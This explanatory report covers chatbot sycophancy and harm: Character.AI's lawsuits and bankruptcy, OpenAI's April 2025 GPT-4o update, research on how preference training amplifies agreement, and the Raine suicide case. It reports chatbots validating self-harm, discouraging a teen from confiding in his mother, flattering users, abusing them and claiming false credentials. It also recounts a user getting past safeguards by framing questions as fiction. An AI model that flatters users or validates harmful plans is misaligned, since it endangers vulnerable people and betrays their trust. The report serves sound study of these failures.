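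Google was a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI's founders. According to Fortune (2026), the families' lawyers argued that Shazeer and de Freitas developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot. In 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

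### The lawsuits that followed

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son unprompted and spoken favourably of it, after which he began to harm himself. The same family alleged that a chatbot had compared their limits on his screen time to emotional abuse that might drive someone to murder.

In September 2025, families filed three more federal lawsuits, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One of the Colorado cases concerns Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. She had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot version of Hero, a character from the video game *Omori*. She also had sexually explicit conversations with other characters, some from children's series, and the chatbots often started these conversations.

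In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida filing described "a mediated settlement in principle", according to LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, and the agreements still needed final terms and court approval.

Kentucky sued the next day, 8 January, accusing Character Technologies and its founders of unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). The complaint contrasts the product with its marketing as harmless entertainment and alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. Much of the detail was redacted until October 2026, when Attorney General Russell Coleman filed an unredacted version.

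Several of the newly public examples are abusive, similar to the replies in the scandals of 2022. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended extreme dieting. Another allegedly encouraged a user who said they were considering self-harm. In March 2025, a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

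Kentucky's examples are weaker evidence than full conversations would be. According to the Reuters report on NDTV, it is unclear how the chats came about, and the filing does not give every user's age, although the state alleges that at least some were children. It is therefore uncertain which replies came in role-play that a user had set up. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence about 2025, because Character.AI had added safety measures since then and one reporter can try only a few conversations.

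Pennsylvania's lawsuit, filed in May 2026, alleges that one of the characters claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist in the state and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides involving ChatGPT, a general assistant not sold as a companion.

### Character.AI's rules for minors

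Character.AI introduced separate rules for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued. Users under 18 got their own model, which handled violence and sex more cautiously, and the company filtered both their messages and the chatbots' replies. It also began to notify users after an hour of continuous use and revised its disclaimers to make clearer that the characters were not real people. Some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality.

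On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, as Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Minors could still read their old conversations and make videos and images with the app. The decision followed pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

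Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but it depended on the company knowing who was under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages. Minors who lie about their age and get past the checks can still use the adult version.

The ban was also voluntary. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. According to Ta Nea, more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's roughly 21 million US accounts, about one in ten, belonged to minors.

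### Bankruptcy and the families

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Character.AI Team, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The lawsuits contributed to the collapse, but according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly because of the cost of computing power and AI specialists.

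The company filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Claims against it go through the bankruptcy court, and the filing can temporarily halt existing lawsuits. The five families' settlements were still neither final nor paid when the company filed, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters. The families may have to wait alongside other creditors.

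Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law permits, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the same service without inheriting the lawsuits, and the families would have to seek compensation from the proceeds of the sale.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash to Smirks and Pangs, a new company with venture-capital backing, and license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The $44.7 million in cash from the two deals may not cover the company's liabilities, which it had estimated at between $50 million and $100 million. Both deals still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 December.

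Disney is also spending money that will not reach the families. It hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The attorneys general objected that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, which remain undecided. The bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google, which can afford to pay.

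Kentucky and Pennsylvania want different things from the bankruptcy than the families do. In October, the states were negotiating a joint settlement and wanted any buyer to protect the chat records and improve safety. The records include conversations in which adults and children told chatbots presented as psychologists about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reported that under the December deal, Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

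### How much of this is sycophancy?

The allegations against Character.AI fall into six groups, and only some of them involve agreement.

| Type of allegation | Example | Is it sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A chatbot encourages a user who is considering self-harm (Kentucky) | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Sewell Setzer falls in love with a character (Garcia) | Partly |
| Sexual content | Characters start explicit conversations with a 13-year-old (Colorado) | Not where the chatbot starts it |
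| Missing safeguards | The company neither alerts a parent nor offers help (Garcia) | No |
| Abuse | A chatbot mocks a user and tells them to kill themselves (Kentucky) | No |
| False credentials | A character claims to be a licensed psychiatrist (Pennsylvania) | No |

Kentucky's example closely fits the definition of validation, because the user mentions a harmful plan and the chatbot supports it, against the user's interest. In the Texas case, the chatbot allegedly raised self-harm itself, so it was not agreeing with anything the user had said. Its alleged remark about screen time would count as validation, because telling a teenager who complains about his parents that they are abusive confirms his grievance.

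The insult about appearance is both toxic and sycophantic. The user already felt unattractive, and the chatbot endorsed that harmful belief in cruel terms. A chatbot that follows the user's lead will agree with self-hatred too, although people usually think of sycophancy as flattery.

Dependence is the hardest group to classify. A character that returns a boy's affection is going along with what he wants, and a fictional declaration of love need not deceive someone who knows it is fiction. The harm may come from months of such exchanges, in which no single message is false or alarming. Li and colleagues' test for sycophancy would probably miss this harm because it checks whether a particular reply became less truthful.

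In Juliana Peralta's case, the chatbot may have failed to act rather than validated her suicidal thoughts. She told a character about them, but that does not prove the character endorsed them. A more honest model might not have helped her unless it also recognised a crisis and acted on it.

Most types of allegation do not involve sycophancy, but validation matters more in the deaths. The most serious claims in the Belgian and Florida cases are that a chatbot went along with a user's wish to die. Character.AI's main remedies addressed age, sexual content and time spent, which are easier to regulate than a chatbot's tendency to agree. An effective age limit would have kept Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta out of these conversations, but not the Belgian man, who was an adult.

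## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the training that rewards agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o, a model it had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, more agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the change, which OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle, reached many more people than Character.AI did.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and reading users' feedback, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

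The update made an existing problem worse. ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before April, according to the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, which drew on Rolling Stone's reporting.

### What OpenAI changed and why its tests missed the problem

OpenAI published two explanations of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a bug in a chatbot's personality. The second post, on 2 May, gave more detail.

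The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and so gave user approval more relative weight. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

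The company called this an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed or whether the update would have gone wrong without it.

Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were one of three kinds of test that could have stopped the launch. Their results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

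OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was therefore a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn thumbs-ups. If users tend to approve of agreement, they will reward it in both training and the test.

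The third test relies on the judgement of experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch. This time, some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the numbers were favourable, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would let some users volunteer to try models early, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

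These are sensible changes, and being able to block a launch on a tester's impression addresses the mistake made in April. OpenAI's promise to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. That should penalise flattery that people tire of within a week, but a lonely person may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

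### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers to users who hold some false belief, and that they prefer the agreeable answer to the honest one in 55 of 100 pairs. The figure is about the size that real data suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons by crowdworkers that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had collected. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in 39.6%. Splitting the ties evenly gives about 55%. (Users were right in many of those comparisons, so the figure for false beliefs alone could differ.)

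The preference model has to turn these choices into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that raters will choose either one. If raters choose agreeable answers over honest ones 55% of the time, the model learns to score the agreeable answers higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training does not correct this difference, because it matches the raters' choices.

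Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. Engineers limit this effect, because a chatbot that changes too much can lose other abilities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard mathematical description, in which a number called β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In this example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 55/45, or 1.22, so ten units multiply them by more than seven.

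| Pressure (β) | Chatbot that agreed 50% of the time at first | 20% at first | 1% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 40% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% | 36% |

At a pressure of 1, a chatbot that starts out undecided ends up agreeing exactly as often as the raters preferred. Higher pressure exaggerates their preference, and at 10 the chatbot agrees with 88% of false beliefs, although no rater wanted that. In the last column, the chatbot almost never agrees with a particular falsehood to begin with, so training has few agreeable answers to favour and moderate pressure barely changes its behaviour. Firm knowledge thus protects a chatbot from agreeing with users who are wrong about the capital of France, but it helps less when a user believes their sister is jealous of them, because the chatbot knows nothing about the sister.

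Companies can also use a preference model without further training by having the chatbot draft several answers and send the one with the highest score. If every agreeable draft scores higher than every honest one, however small the difference, the chatbot will send an agreeable answer whenever it drafts one. A chatbot that agrees in 20% of its drafts would then agree in 59% of replies chosen from four drafts and 97% of those chosen from sixteen. In practice, the scores of agreeable and honest drafts overlap, so the effect is weaker.

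Shapira and colleagues point out that training does not always increase agreement when most raters prefer it, because a few intense dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose nine in ten agreeable answers are mildly flattering and beat the honest answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is appalling and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeable answers win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is lower than the honest answers' score. Gentle training therefore reduces agreement. Stronger training raises it again, because the chatbot stops writing the appalling answers and keeps the flattering ones. At a training pressure of 1, a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would agree about 57% of the time. Raters who firmly reject shocking endorsements may therefore train a chatbot to avoid them but leave it agreeing in ways that look harmless.

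The researchers tested the theory on trivia questions and common misconceptions. They added a user's wrong belief to each question and generated 128 answers, half under instructions to go along with the belief and half under instructions to correct it. They scored the answers with publicly available preference models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the theory predicted, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of drafts increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

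They also worked out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.20, equal to the gap that the raters created. Applying it requires identifying which beliefs are false and recognising soft endorsement. Both are hardest in conversations like the one about a brother-in-law who opens the post. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

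### What raters and preference models favour

Researchers were describing this problem before most people had used a chatbot. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) gave models multiple-choice questions from imaginary users who first described themselves and their views, for instance on politics or philosophy. The models tended to give answers that suited the user. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), larger models tended to do so more, so scale alone would not solve the problem.

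In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether five chatbots in public use, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, behaved this way. The chatbots praised an argument or poem more when users said they liked it or had written it. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet if asked.

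Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the ratings. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but the raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An answer with a six-point advantage would win 56 times in 100, close to the figure in the worked example.

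In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 rated the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts, so these percentages indicate how easily a fluent falsehood can fool a rater but overstate how often an ordinary sycophantic reply would win.

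Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta dispute the broad conclusion that people have taught chatbots to flatter by rewarding agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement, then checked whether raters had preferred the more agreeable answer. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

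| Set of ratings | Who rated | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right. This is good evidence that raters do not simply enjoy flattery, but weaker evidence that the ratings are harmless. Optimisation can turn a small gap into a large one, as in the worked example, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on these ratings. They also concede that a preference model might learn to reward agreement in general, even from cases where the agreement was deserved.

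The largest number in the table comes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who often preferred the more agreeable answer when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as a quarrel with friends or family. People who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconception in the question, and Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by strangers. If they are right, the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 was particularly risky, because the person who clicked the button had usually written the message. Character.AI's star ratings have the same weakness.

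### Agreement without approval ratings

Sycophancy can also come from training that doesn't use human ratings. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared PaLM-8B, a Google base model, with Flan-PaLM-8B, which Google had trained further on example tasks with set answers. Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26% more often. Larger models again did worse. The models rejected some false addition statements when the user gave no opinion but accepted them when the user did, so ignorance can't explain their agreement. Training them on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion reduced the problem.

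Sharma and colleagues found something similar in Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of its training had probably contributed. Only some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning. When the researchers had the preference model choose among more and more drafts, the chatbot repeated fewer of users' errors. Still, a preference model prompted to value truth consistently chose less sycophantic answers than the original did.

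Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026; preprint 2025) showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a company can increase agreement without collecting new ratings. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies, and tested the models before and after this training on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

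Before the extra training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap between the warm models and the originals was 11.9 points when the question included an expression of sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. A sad and mistaken user resembles the vulnerable users in the court cases, although a trivia question carries far less risk.

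The researchers tested other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but length accounted for little of the difference. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, brief and emotionally neutral), their error rates ranged from three percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently.

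Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause is the text models first learn from. People who are being kind often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradiction. The experiment cannot show what a model without human-feedback training would do, because all five models had already had their makers' usual training. It does show that a choice of style, which a company might regard as harmless, can cause the problem.

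Replacing human raters with software does not necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded agreement anyway. The rule for supportiveness, for example, favoured answers that validated the user's views and marked down those that challenged them. The researchers trained copies of a small Meta model under each rule, and other copies under rules that rewarded the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps of training, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies and the second in 36.9%, and the gap was still growing. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities that were likely to cause trouble, and 20 qualities chosen at random had mixed effects, so the results show that the fault can occur but not how often.

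A chatbot can become more agreeable after its training is over. Many services give a chatbot stored information about the user, as ChatGPT's memory does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's message and compared the replies of 14 models with and without it. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average, and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of a different person made little difference. An experiment with invented profiles cannot establish what ChatGPT's memory did in April 2025, but it makes OpenAI's suspicion about it more plausible. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that how certain a user sounds also has a measurable effect on how sycophantic the reply is.

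### Did removing abuse cause the agreement?

In the strong version of the replacement story, companies made chatbots agreeable by suppressing abuse, because the training that stopped chatbots from insulting people also stopped them from contradicting anyone. If that were true, companies would have to choose between rude chatbots and dangerously flattering ones.

The experiments mostly count against the idea that training chatbots to avoid harmful replies made them sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained on ratings of helpfulness but not to avoid harmful replies. For Claude 2, Anthropic used human judgements to make the model helpful and an AI's judgements to make it harmless, and Sharma and colleagues found that the human ratings of helpfulness rewarded agreement.

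Ibrahim and colleagues also found evidence that a model's sycophancy can change without its civility changing. Their warm models became more sycophantic but refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a harmful request is not the same as being civil. Their cold models are more direct evidence, because they contradicted users more readily but in a neutral tone, without insults. In July 2025, by contrast, Grok posted abuse because it went along with abusive users.

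OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update does not fit the strong claim either. The company had added a reward for pleasing the user, but it had not tightened its rules against insults.

One result does give the claim some support. The Meta study included a scoring rule for social harmony, which rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training under that rule led to about four percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training under the opposite rule. A company that asked raters to punish rudeness might get a similar result if the raters counted contradiction as rude. But none of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a model only to be less abusive and then measure how often it agrees.

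The weaker claim that optimising for approval both discouraged insults and encouraged agreement is easier to defend. But approval only partly explains either effect. Human-feedback training alone did not make the InstructGPT models less toxic, and agreement also appears in models that never learned from ratings.

The two bodies of evidence about agreement are compatible. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, optimisation multiplies the odds of answers that the model was already inclined to give. The inclination to agree seems to come from human writing, since polite people avoid contradiction, and training for approval can then strengthen it. The contribution of each probably differs between models, and no study has measured it for GPT-4o, whose training data and reward signals OpenAI has not published. The April 2025 update is still a useful case because the same model became more sycophantic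 within days of a change in training and less so when OpenAI reversed it. However, OpenAI had changed too many things at once for outsiders to tell which was responsible.

### GPT-4o after the rollback

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as more balanced. The model was still somewhat sycophantic, and complaints continued. In the 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments that Noshin and colleagues collected, one user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April and became overly agreeable only after May, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account. Users' memories of a changing product are unreliable, and OpenAI's releases are hard to follow from outside the company.

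*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT told the user that their feelings were completely justified and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that acting on the reply would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Another user warned that people in a vulnerable state could easily come to feel a genuine human connection with the chatbot.

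About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and about 2.6% concerned delusions. These figures are weak evidence of how common either problem is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and counted the themes by keyword. Some users described a dependence on ChatGPT that they recognised but could not easily end.

This attachment complicates withdrawing an agreeable model, because the users who depend on it most are likely to miss it most. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users were already making similar complaints about its successor, ChatGPT 5, including the Reddit user with health anxiety who wrote that ChatGPT agreed with everything.

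## The suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o more agreeable. He had been using the earlier version. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, four of them over deaths.

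The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, not findings. A complaint gives one side's account, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote, so even accurate quotations can give a misleading picture of the whole conversation.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

According to the family's filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for homework. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and California's driving rules. In late autumn he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. Its reply was similarly gentle when he wrote that his dog and grandmother had died and that he felt nothing.

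Most readers would find little wrong with these replies, although his parents object that ChatGPT did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. In December, he wrote that knowing he could end his life calmed him when his anxiety was bad. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'" because it can feel like regaining control. A therapist might also tell a patient that such thoughts are common, but would normally then ask how serious they were.

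His parents allege that ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with him in January 2025. They say he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April and told ChatGPT about every attempt. After the first, he wrote that he felt like an idiot, and ChatGPT replied that he was not one and that what he had done was not weakness. On 7 April he said he wanted to die on the first day of the next school year, after seeing whether anything had changed. ChatGPT answered, "That makes complete sense." If the quotation is fair, ChatGPT endorsed a plan to die, which is a clear case of sycophantic validation.

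The family also alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from people who might have helped. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let him see. On 24 March, after he tried to get his mother to notice an injury and she did not comment on it, ChatGPT told him, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, after he had a difficult conversation with her about his mental health, it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there.

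That last reply may be the most damaging in the complaint, and it does not fit the definition of sycophancy well. Adam had proposed a way to be rescued, and a chatbot that agreed with him would have encouraged it. ChatGPT argued against the idea, the safest he had suggested, and offered itself as the place where someone would first see him. He had earlier told ChatGPT that it alone knew about his attempts, so the reply may have followed from the secretive relationship they had developed over months.

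Shortly before his death, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint dates this exchange to five days before his death in one paragraph and to 10 April, the day before his death, in another. His parents allege that in his final conversation with ChatGPT, it gave him practical information about preparations he had photographed, so the alleged failure there is supplying dangerous information rather than validation.

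Even by the family's account, ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. It sometimes added crisis resources to its answers about methods. When he announced that he would die that night, it gently suggested that he reach out to someone. After the third attempt, it warned him that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. On 10 March, it told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to", which is close to what a trained listener might say. But ChatGPT did not urge him to seek help consistently. On 4 April, it gave him first-aid instructions, and when he replied that his injuries were minor, it went back to discussing his depression.

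### What OpenAI's systems allegedly recorded

OpenAI runs software that estimates how likely each message or image is to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". By March, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m.

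His parents say that despite these records, no system ended a conversation, alerted them or transferred him to a person. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to block requests. ChatGPT could have refused questions about suicide methods in the same way. The comparison is a weaker argument for ending the conversation, which could leave a suicidal person more alone. A message to his parents would have avoided that problem. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the family sued.

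The complaint also states that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, six times as often. This comparison is limited evidence, because ChatGPT would also use the word when telling him to call a suicide hotline. The score for the last photograph he sent is stronger evidence. According to his parents, the software rated the photograph's self-harm risk at 0%, even though he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. A photograph scored on its own may look harmless even when the conversation makes the danger obvious.

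Unlike the toxicity scores for Comment Robert, the Weibo chatbot, these scores showed danger, but the danger was in the user's messages. The complaint describes no system that checked whether ChatGPT's replies endorsed what he had written.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. Among other arguments, it wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

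OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had tried to help, directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management (2025). The family does not deny that ChatGPT suggested help, so the dispute is mostly about what else it wrote. Even if every suggestion had followed a flagged message, 100 suggestions would cover only about a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. One also can't tell from the total whether a suggestion came before or after a reply that undermined it. On 27 March, the suggestion to get medical attention and the advice not to confide in his mother came within hours of each other.

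OpenAI's lawyers also argued that, to the extent that anything "caused" the 16-year-old's death, the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to a Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and warned users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reported that OpenAI also said he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures.

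The family's own complaint gives some support to the argument about protective measures. Once, in March, after ChatGPT had responded with crisis resources, Adam claimed to be asking about a fictional character, and it then answered him. His parents reply that ChatGPT itself had just suggested that he might be writing fiction. Less than two weeks earlier, he had also told it that he often fantasised about killing himself. A person who had read those earlier messages would have had good reason to doubt his claim about a character.

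The word "unforeseeable" is harder for OpenAI to defend. The company had rules for conversations about suicide and software to detect them, so it evidently expected some users to raise the subject. It could still argue that it did not foresee this combination of deception, long use and repeated attempts.

The argument about other causes is probably the most serious. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The complaint quotes a message in which he says the thoughts began when he was about 11. According to OpenAI, he also said that he had got detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. His parents could not contradict him at the time because they found the conversations only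 after his death.

The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI says the model passed mental-health testing before its release, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Adam's parents cite a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on single questions, where it scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions. In longer, more realistic conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. Both sides could be right, because a model can pass tests that are easier than conversations like Adam's, which lasted for months.

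Finally, OpenAI invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, such as a harmful post by a user of a social network. But OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, and the American law firm Houston Harbaugh treats it as an open question whether the law protects a company in that position. If a court accepted this defence, it could end much of the case without deciding whether ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

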